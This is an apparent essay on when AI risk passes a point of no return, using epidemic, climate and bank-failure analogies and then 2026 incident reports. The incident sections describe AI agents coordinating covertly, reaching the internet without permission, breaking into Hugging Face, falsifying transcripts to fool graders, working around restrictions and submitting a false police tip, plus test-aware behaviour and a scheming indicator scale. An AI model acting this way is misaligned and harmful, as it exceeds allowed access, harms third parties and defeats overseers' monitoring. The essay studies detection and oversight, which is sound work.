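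### Which parts of AI could spread like a virus

AI would resemble COVID-19 only if something dangerous multiplied at a steady rate, mostly unseen, with plenty of room left to grow. Copies of a misaligned AI spreading across the internet would fit this description well. If they doubled every three days, the arithmetic would be the same as in the table.

AI capability in general fits the epidemic comparison less well. It grows more slowly than a virus spreads, and companies publicize each advance to attract customers. At the five-month doubling time that EleutherAI assumes for AI labour, a two-week delay adds only about 7%. But if a legislature needs two years to pass a law, AI labour would double nearly five times in that period, growing 28-fold. How far an institution falls behind depends on how many doublings occur before it acts, so a slow institution can fall as far behind AI as a faster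 one falls behind a virus.

The virus also couldn't change its behaviour in response to tests, so as countries tested more people, they found more of the infections. In Europe, the share detected rose from 35 to 77 per 1,000 in the six days to 14 March. A misaligned AI that could recognize a test might behave well during it, and then more testing wouldn't necessarily reveal more of the misalignment. Public attention to AI progress is therefore a good reason to expect people to notice a large jump in AI systems' abilities, but a weaker reason to expect them to notice a change in what those systems are trying to do.

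Many alarming exponential trends level off. Davis and colleagues estimate that by 4 July 2020, between 0.19% and 13.2% of people in European countries had caught the virus, far fewer than the early doubling would have implied. But much of that levelling off happened because governments imposed restrictions, so it would be odd to cite it as a reason not to act. AI progress could slow without anyone intending it, for example because companies run short of chips, electricity or money. If it levelled off below the point at which AI could take control, waiting would have done no harm. We can't tell from early growth figures whether it will, just as we can't tell from the first rows of the table where growth will stop.

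### Warming that past emissions have already caused

The common belief that carbon dioxide has already made a great deal of future warming unavoidable is mostly wrong. Climate change is a popular comparison for AI because of this belief.

The belief rests on confusing two situations. In one, people keep the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant. The planet then keeps warming for a long time, because the deep ocean warms slowly. But people would have to go on emitting to keep the amount constant, since oceans and plants absorb some carbon dioxide every year. In the other situation, people stop emitting. The amount in the air then falls, which counteracts the delayed warming from the ocean.

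*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline* (Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in ten climate models. In each model, people emitted ten billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and then stopped abruptly. Fifty years later, the slow ocean response had added an average of 0.216 °C and the falling carbon dioxide had removed 0.231 °C, so the net change was close to zero. The two effects still nearly cancelled when Sanderson and colleagues refitted their analysis in August 2026 after comments from reviewers.

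That average conceals some disagreement. Eight of the ten models cooled slightly and two warmed, and the results spread over about 0.6 °C. The balance may also fail in a hotter world. Preliminary results from Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, show little change after emissions stop at up to 2 °C of warming, but most models go on warming if emissions stop at a higher level. (Stopping every kind of pollution at once would also cause some temporary warming, because certain particles in the air reflect sunlight.)

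Future warming therefore depends mainly on future emissions. Existing power stations, cars and steelworks still create a kind of commitment, because people will be reluctant to scrap them, but nothing physical prevents their owners from shutting them down.

The corresponding question for AI is what would happen if everyone stopped developing it tomorrow. Nobody could recall the models that people have already downloaded, and users would find new ways to apply them, some harmful. But without new training runs the danger would probably grow much more slowly, unless existing systems could improve or copy themselves without human help. If they can't, AI's momentum, like that of the power stations, comes from investment and rivalry, which may be very hard to overcome but don't remove people's ability to stop. If existing systems can do so, the danger would keep growing after development stopped,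 and people would have to find and remove the systems already running.

### Ice sheets and slow thresholds

Ice sheets show a stronger form of commitment. Parts of them have a threshold beyond which ice loss causes further loss. In Greenland, for example, melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which melts it faster.

Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, found that Antarctica has several such thresholds in different places. They gradually raised the temperature in a computer model and followed each of 18 basins over the long term. The first threshold may be as low as 1–2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels. Beyond it, West Antarctica eventually loses about 40% of its marine ice, which rests on ground below sea level. Parts of East Antarctica that hold enough ice to raise sea level by about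 five metres become unstable between 2 °C and 5 °C of warming.

The world has already warmed by about 1.3 °C, which is within the range for the first threshold. The Potsdam Institute's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) says that the West Antarctic loss may therefore already be under way, but would take centuries. As Ricarda Winkelmann put it, "Crossing a tipping point doesn't mean immediate collapse." People living on the coast might notice nothing unusual for generations. The gap between the last effective date and visible catastrophe could be longer here than in almost any AI scenario.

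It isn't certain that the date has passed. The Potsdam Institute's *Scientists say next few years vital to securing the future* (2025) warns that very little further ocean warming could trigger the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by four metres over hundreds of years, but that immediate cuts in emissions could still prevent it. Scientists have excellent thermometers and satellites, and ice can't deceive them as an AI might, but they still can't say which side of the threshold the world is on. Close observation of AI might likewise reveal a good deal about its progress without revealing the critical level.

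Crossing the threshold may also not be final. In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) used two ice-sheet models to test whether later cooling could save the ice. Greenland's threshold in these models lies between 1.7 °C and 2.3 °C of warming. If warming stays above it, most or all of the ice eventually melts. But because the ice responds slowly, the world could warm by 6 °C or more by 2100 and still keep most of the ice sheet, provided that warming fell below 1.5 °C within a few centuries. That would require removing enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and slower cooling would lead to greater ice loss. When cooling to near today's temperature took 1,000 years, melting temporarily raised the sea by up to about 1.25 metres. When it took more than 5,000 years, the whole ice sheet could disappear before it grew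 back.

The last date for effective action can therefore come after warming crosses the threshold, depending on whether the world has a way to cool the planet. Without one, the world runs out of options once warming has passed the threshold for good. Large-scale carbon removal may give it centuries more.

Gradual disempowerment is the AI risk most like the slow melting of an ice sheet. A country might cross a threshold at which its dependence on AI starts to increase by itself, yet keep enough skilled people and working institutions to reverse course for another 20 years. The slowness that hides the harm would also leave time to reverse it. The comparison fails if the AI responds to attempts to reverse course. Unlike an ice sheet, an AI that wanted to keep its position could resist those attempts, or act sooner than it had intended. It could also act far more quickly than an ice sheet melts,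 so there might be only days to respond after the threshold is crossed.

### A bank that published its losses

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, came close to insolvency in full view of its investors and regulators. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, mostly backed by government-guaranteed mortgages. The bonds were almost certain to be repaid, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose, because buyers could then get a better return elsewhere.

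Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives an average duration of 6.2 years for the bonds the bank intended to hold to maturity, so each percentage point rise in rates reduced their value by roughly 6.2%. On $91 billion of bonds, that is about $5.6 billion per point. A rise of less than three points was therefore enough to cause a $15 billion loss. The bank's equity, the difference between what it owned and what it owed, was $16 billion.

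Accounting rules allowed the bank to value these bonds at what it had paid, as long as it didn't sell them, so the loss didn't reduce its reported equity. But the bank disclosed the lower market value on the face of its balance sheet, as *Chart of the week* from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, points out. Anyone could subtract the market value from the reported value and see that a forced sale would wipe out nearly all the equity.

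Investors had been increasing their bets against the bank's shares since April 2022, and *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter* (Lee, 2023) reports on one who warned about the bank in public. Presentations at supervisors' meetings in September and October 2022 covered unrealised losses at banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. Yet on 1 March 2023, nine days before the bank failed, 12 share analysts recommended buying, 11 holding and only one selling, and its credit ratings hadn't changed for years.

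In testimony to the US Senate, Kupiec (2023) called it "shocking" that the bank's examiners hadn't appreciated the effect of rising rates, since the bank reported the relevant figures every quarter. In the examiners' defence, a standard measure of the bank's strength, its core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, left out the losses on these bonds, so it stood at 12%, better than the 10% average for large banks. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that the bank's annual filing no longer included a voluntary measure of how interest rates affected its value. This made the danger a little harder to see, but the bank still reported the main figures.

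On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss and needed to raise new capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, nearly a quarter of all deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank.

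The managers' last chance to act effectively was probably sometime in 2022, when they could still have raised capital calmly or kept the hedges that protected the bank against rising rates. They removed hedges instead. The public saw a crisis only in March 2023, so the gap was perhaps several months to a year. For most of that time, the evidence was in the published accounts.

### Rescuing the other banks

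*Monetary tightening and US bank fragility in 2023* (2023) calculates that one in ten American banks had larger unrecognized losses and less capital than Silicon Valley Bank, although only one in a hundred relied more on uninsured depositors. If half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money, almost 190 banks could have been unable to repay even their insured depositors in full.

After the run on Silicon Valley Bank had begun, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones. It also let banks borrow against their bonds at face value so that they wouldn't have to sell at a loss, according to a lecture published by ABFER, an Asian finance research organization. Shareholders in the failed bank lost everything, and the other banks' losses on their bonds remained, but the immediate danger of further runs fell. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility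 in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) concludes that many more banks would have been at risk of runs without official intervention. The rescue came too late for the bank itself, but it saved the wider banking system.

It also shows that a hidden weakness needn't end in disaster. Insolvency on paper, like Apollo's state of vulnerability, leads to catastrophe only if something triggers it, and most of these banks never met such a trigger.

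Something similar could happen with AI if companies and governments came to depend on systems that were less trustworthy than they seemed, while published test results already contained the warning signs. Everyone could carry on because nothing had gone wrong yet, just as the bank could carry on while depositors withdrew little money. Close scrutiny of AI is only limited reassurance, because analysts, rating agencies and government examiners all watched Silicon Valley Bank, and most of them were looking at measures that made it seem healthy.

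The AI case differs from the bank run in two large ways. An outsider could look up the size of the bank's weakness in dollars, but nobody has a comparable figure for how far an AI system can be trusted. Unlike the depositors, an AI preparing a treacherous turn would also have a hidden plan. It might act on that plan sooner if it saw people preparing to withdraw its access, much as the bank's announcement that it was repairing its finances set off the run.

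The rescue worked because the Federal Reserve was outside the failing system. It kept no money at Silicon Valley Bank, and because it can create dollars, depositors' withdrawals couldn't exhaust its funds. A late rescue from AI would need an authority in a similar position, able to cut off power or computing without relying on the systems it was trying to stop. If its own communications, intelligence and security ran on those systems, it would depend on them much as depositors depended on the bank.

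## What tests and incidents show about noticing in time

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the relevant figures but misjudged them. AI companies also keep detailed records, including test results, security alerts and transcripts of what their models do. In 2026 those records contained evidence of several serious failures, and the companies have since published enough dates to work out how long they took to understand it. None of the failures was a point of no return, but they provide real measurements of detection lag, the time between a process becoming dangerous and anyone noticing. A hidden loss of control would probably be harder to notice than any of these failures.

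### What a test can miss

Governments and companies hope that tests will reveal a dangerous model before it does damage. Tests can do this only if the model performs as well as it can and behaves as it would elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) collects findings that cast doubt on both conditions. AI systems have changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, concealed their reasoning from inspection tools, and learned deception because training rewarded it.

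A low score is ambiguous even when a model isn't hiding what it can do. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Many of these are probably impossible, as the test's creators had warned some might be. But a model gets the same score whether it lacks the skill, isn't trying, or has been given an impossible task, so a score by itself shows only the least that the model can do.

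A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In several hacking exercises, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real systems. SecurityWeek reports that in one of these cases, the model treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in 1%.

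Anthropic checked whether this mistake fully explained another of the attacks. Researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

OpenAI measured how readily its models broke into infrastructure they had no permission to touch during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions than in the bare research setting. Tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous, as well as safer, than it is in ordinary use. This is limited comfort, because companies also run their newest models in research settings, and the year's most serious incident began in one.

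Auditors have a further problem if they can't trust the record of what a model did. After that incident, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined transcripts of OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were preparing for an automated grader that they expected to check their methods. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR did not set out to check this claim. The 7% is also not a detection rate, which would require knowing how many falsifications METR missed.

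### Three warnings before a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for developers. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization. Its technical report gives the following dates.

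| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent stuck on a training task leaves a note asking other agents for a file. Others find such notes and begin to exchange messages. |
| 26 May | Some agents have reached the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent doing so. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and decide that the test need not stop. |
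| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over a shared software service. They take it offline and close the gaps they know about. |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume. The next day, agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who did it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to realize that its own agents were probably responsible. |
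| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping the tests at any time until about 10 July. It recognized what had happened on 20 July, about ten days too late to prevent it and four days after the harm became public. Staff had first seen an agent on the internet without permission about 55 days before OpenAI recognized the break-in.

Staff had three warnings in the six and a half weeks before the break-in. An alert about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test, and in early July staff treated the problem as a software fault. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

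The delay also let training strengthen the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents had a working message board and a way onto the internet. During one of the training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply. The repairs in early July therefore closed one channel but did not change the model, which had learned to look for others. This resembles the self-propagating misbehaviour in EleutherAI's model.

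OpenAI noticed when it did partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. The alert two days later was about agent activity inside OpenAI's network that was not part of the attack. Staff made the connection to the breach when they found login details that Hugging Face had already replaced because of it. Hugging Face might have worked it out without the alert, because its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

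The agents moved much faster than the people investigating them. They had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of its machines. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to suspect its own agents, and nine more to shut down the last version of the research model that it found running.

Understanding the attack took longer still. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Three people couldn't read nearly that much material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Companies that keep complete records may still be slow to understand them.

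### A police tip in the spam folder

A much smaller incident on the night of 18 July involved a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip as if it were a witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

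The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, and neither the company nor the police had known about it before then. The detection lag was 72 days. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and the public on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

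Anthropic disclosed several other actions in the same report. Claude models ran commands on a university's server, used access keys they found in the settings of a local government's map, and searched a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The company says that in most of these cases, a model that couldn't complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone, and it judges that all the cases had minimal real-world impact.

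Hugging Face announced a serious attack within five days of its start, while a trivial false tip went unnoticed in two organizations' records for ten weeks. This pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes for early warning shots, because victims have the least reason to look while the harm is still small, which is when a warning is most useful.

Late disclosure can add a second delay. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed the login details for websites belonging to three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time, but the company didn't disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it, and the public learned of it about four months after the test.

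### What outsiders learned inside Anthropic

Faster AI research has no victim who might report it, so METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. It examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

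On the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

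If AI development doubles in speed, as much progress happens during a 72-day delay as used to happen during a 144-day delay. To catch problems at the same stage of development, a company would have to notice them in half the time.

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is plausible and will be hard to resolve, because rivals may be able to use good evidence of how AI speeds up research to speed up their own. METR did have the right to say which of its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers at least know which ones they are taking on trust.

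Inside access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, because "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

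In Anthropic's defence, 1.97 is below two, and the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Neither side could have settled the question by measuring more carefully that month. If the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say which day the rate passed 2. Even after weeks of privileged access, METR had a wide range and a judgement call, unlike the ideal observer in the model by Li and colleagues. If a government requires proof that a company has crossed such a threshold, it may not get that proof until many months later.

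### A scale for warnings

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose a more systematic way to watch for loss of control. They borrow it from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what an approaching threat would look like and then record each sign as it appears. Their seven indicators are:

- *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment
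- *manipulation*, including coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- *deception*
- *self-preserving behaviour*, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- *unauthorized resource acquisition*
- *goal misgeneralization*, when a system competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- *drift*, the gradual loss of alignment over successive deployments

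The report then grades the overall situation.

| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
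| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with corrective measures failing |

The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma says that people can still correct course at level 3, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4. A point of no return would therefore lie somewhere in the top two levels.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the scale is to apply. It came out of a test, which suggests level 1. But it also combined deception, coordination between AI systems and unauthorized access to resources, and it did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. OpenAI regained control within days, so by Verma's criterion it belongs no higher than level 3. The scale combines where something happened, how bad it was and whether people could reverse it, and only reversibility bears directly on the point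 of no return. It would also be useful to record how long people took to regain control after each incident, because lengthening recovery times would be a warning even if every incident ended well.

The scale also depends on what people observe, so successful concealment would keep the level low. Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the most dangerous scenario is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. Systematic records would help if companies used them to recognize a pattern in events they now dismiss one at a time as glitches.

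### Reasons for reassurance

People did find all these failures, usually within weeks, and the damage was limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. It stopped training and running the research model and let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts. Its disclosure also led to others. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress had proposed a bill on emergency shutdowns, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

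The behaviour was narrow, and none of it looks like the covert preparation Bostrom describes. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and they wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders. There was little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic says that in its hacking incidents Claude kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never attempted to hide evidence.

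Better use of existing tools would also have helped. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, but the research tests ran without it. OpenAI later ran the system on a sample of the attack transcripts, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Automatic blocking could cut the lag from weeks to seconds for failures that the monitors recognize.

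These facts are also only partly reassuring, because companies took weeks to recognize the behaviour of systems that were barely hiding it from people, and would probably take longer with a system that was trying to hide it. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. As in Christiano's account of failure, companies that get good at fixing crude misbehaviour may see fewer incidents without removing the dangerous kinds.

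### Incidents that nobody has found

Known incidents make detection look faster than it is, because the ones that take longest to notice are not yet known. Suppose companies notice half of all incidents after ten days and the other half after two years. At the end of the first year, they would know only about incidents from the ten-day half, so they would calculate an average delay of ten days instead of the true average of 370.

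Searching twice doesn't solve the problem. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many of a second catch carry marks. If the first catch is 3 fish and the second is 4, of which 3 are marked, the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none are left to find. Anthropic's searches for hacking incidents gave the same numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the first search found three and a wider scan of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four.

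But the fish calculation assumes that the two catches are independent and every fish is equally easy to catch. One company ran both searches, so anything its monitors couldn't detect could have escaped both. Anthropic published its second report on hacking incidents on 9 September and found the false police tip less than three weeks later. Anyone searching for models that had reached the internet by mistake would have no reason to flag a model that Anthropic had sent there on purpose.

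Tests of new safeguards on old incidents have the same weakness. Anthropic's latest monitoring tools blocked every case in its October report, but the engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

Companies could measure their detection rate more directly by hiding examples of misbehaviour in their own logs without telling the people who monitor them. If the monitors found 40 of 50 planted examples and four real incidents, that would suggest about five real incidents had occurred. Companies could also run new audits on archived models, as EleutherAI recommends. Both methods work best for misbehaviour that people have already thought of, and nobody has a detection rate for a plan devised by an AI more capable than its auditors.

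## Whether competition has already made stopping infeasible

A company that catches a dangerous model in time must still give something up to act on the discovery, and its rivals may not do the same. Competitive lock-in occurs when such rivalry, between companies or states, makes stopping AI development infeasible for all of them. If the world is already locked in, the point of no return has passed for anyone who can't end the rivalry, even though no AI system has taken power.

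Stuart Russell thinks the heads of the AI companies are stuck in a race. In the conversation that Gardels reports, Russell says that a chief executive who held back the next system until the control problem was solved would ruin the company and be fired by its investors. One of these executives told Russell that governments won't step in effectively before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible one later.

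### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either to develop AGI carefully or to race. The winner receives a payoff *A* and the loser a smaller payoff *B*. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if either country races, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and uncontrolled AI.

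Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that races. The expected payoffs then depend on the shared cost.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays better whatever the other country does, so both race and get 5, although both would get 6 if neither raced. When the cost is 3, the game is a coordination game. A country with a careful rival does worse by racing, so restraint is stable once both have adopted it. The game changes from one type to the other when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the careful country's chance of winning. Here that is 0.25 × 8, or 2.

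At either cost, a country that expects its rival to race does better to race too. It will bear the shared cost anyway, and holding back only makes it less likely to win. Fear of the danger is therefore not enough to stop a race. Each country also needs good reason to believe the other is holding back, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

This result assumes that two racers create no more danger than one, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If the harm were 3 with one racer and 6 with two, a country facing a racing rival would get a payoff of 1 by holding back and 0 by racing. A country that took the danger seriously enough would then stop even if its rival kept racing.

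In another version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns something from ordinary AI. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and careful development earns 0.5 more per round than racing. Restraint is then stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below a third. If the cost is 3 and racing earns 0.5 more per round, restraint is stable only when that chance is above a third. AI companies may be closer to the second case, since a new model brings in money at once and the worst dangers come later. If so, a slowdown could become easier to agree on as the danger gets closer.

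### Offers to stop and actual delays

Russell also says that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does. Their published statements differ from his summary and from each other. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* quotes both men at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." In another session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

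Amodei (2026) has since called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build AI safely, but he does want to slow down.

These offers are some evidence of which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would like its rivals to stop while it carried on, so it would break any deal it could break unnoticed. A company that would keep to a joint pause is in a coordination game and mainly needs assurance that the others will keep to it too. But the offer is easy to make, and a company that planned to cheat would make it too.

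Companies' actions are better evidence, but in 2026 they were mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as would be expected if competition had made stopping infeasible. The organizers of a Center for AI Safety statement later held that decision against it. But OpenAI paused some of its frontier model development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

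Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei, its CEO, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

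Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and a short delay is very different from the indefinite one Russell had in mind. Still, the rise suggests that a leading company can slow down a little on its own without losing investors' support.

The six-week delay is also small compared with the pace of progress. Amodei called it "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, it could stop work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. The 14-day wait is also short. Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, four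 to six times as long as Anthropic has accepted alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits the wait Anthropic will accept on its own.

Many people inside the companies want that kind of outside help. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Companies may not be able to arrange one themselves because, as Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

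Critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a worry that safety rules may entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to comply. These are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules. But a selfish motive also makes the leaders' offers more believable, since a company in front has something to gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, though the companies behind it have less reason to agree.

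Conditional promises are also weak because the company usually judges whether the condition holds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

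### Money and dependence

Five large technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is invested in the same shares. If a halt to AI development halved their value, the country would lose about a sixth of its wealth.

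A president would need very strong evidence of danger to accept that loss, and more evidence each year as the investment grows. But the loss would be reversible. Governments can break contracts and compensate the owners, and stock markets have recovered from crashes. The data centres would still exist, and companies could keep selling access to the models they already had.

For the same reason, dependence on AI services is a smaller obstacle to stopping development than it seems. A hospital that relies on today's AI can keep using it if nobody trains a better one. Dependence becomes a serious problem when people already rely on the dangerous system. Even then, they can stop using it as long as they remember how to do the work themselves, though this gets harder over time.

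### Knowledge that nobody can recall

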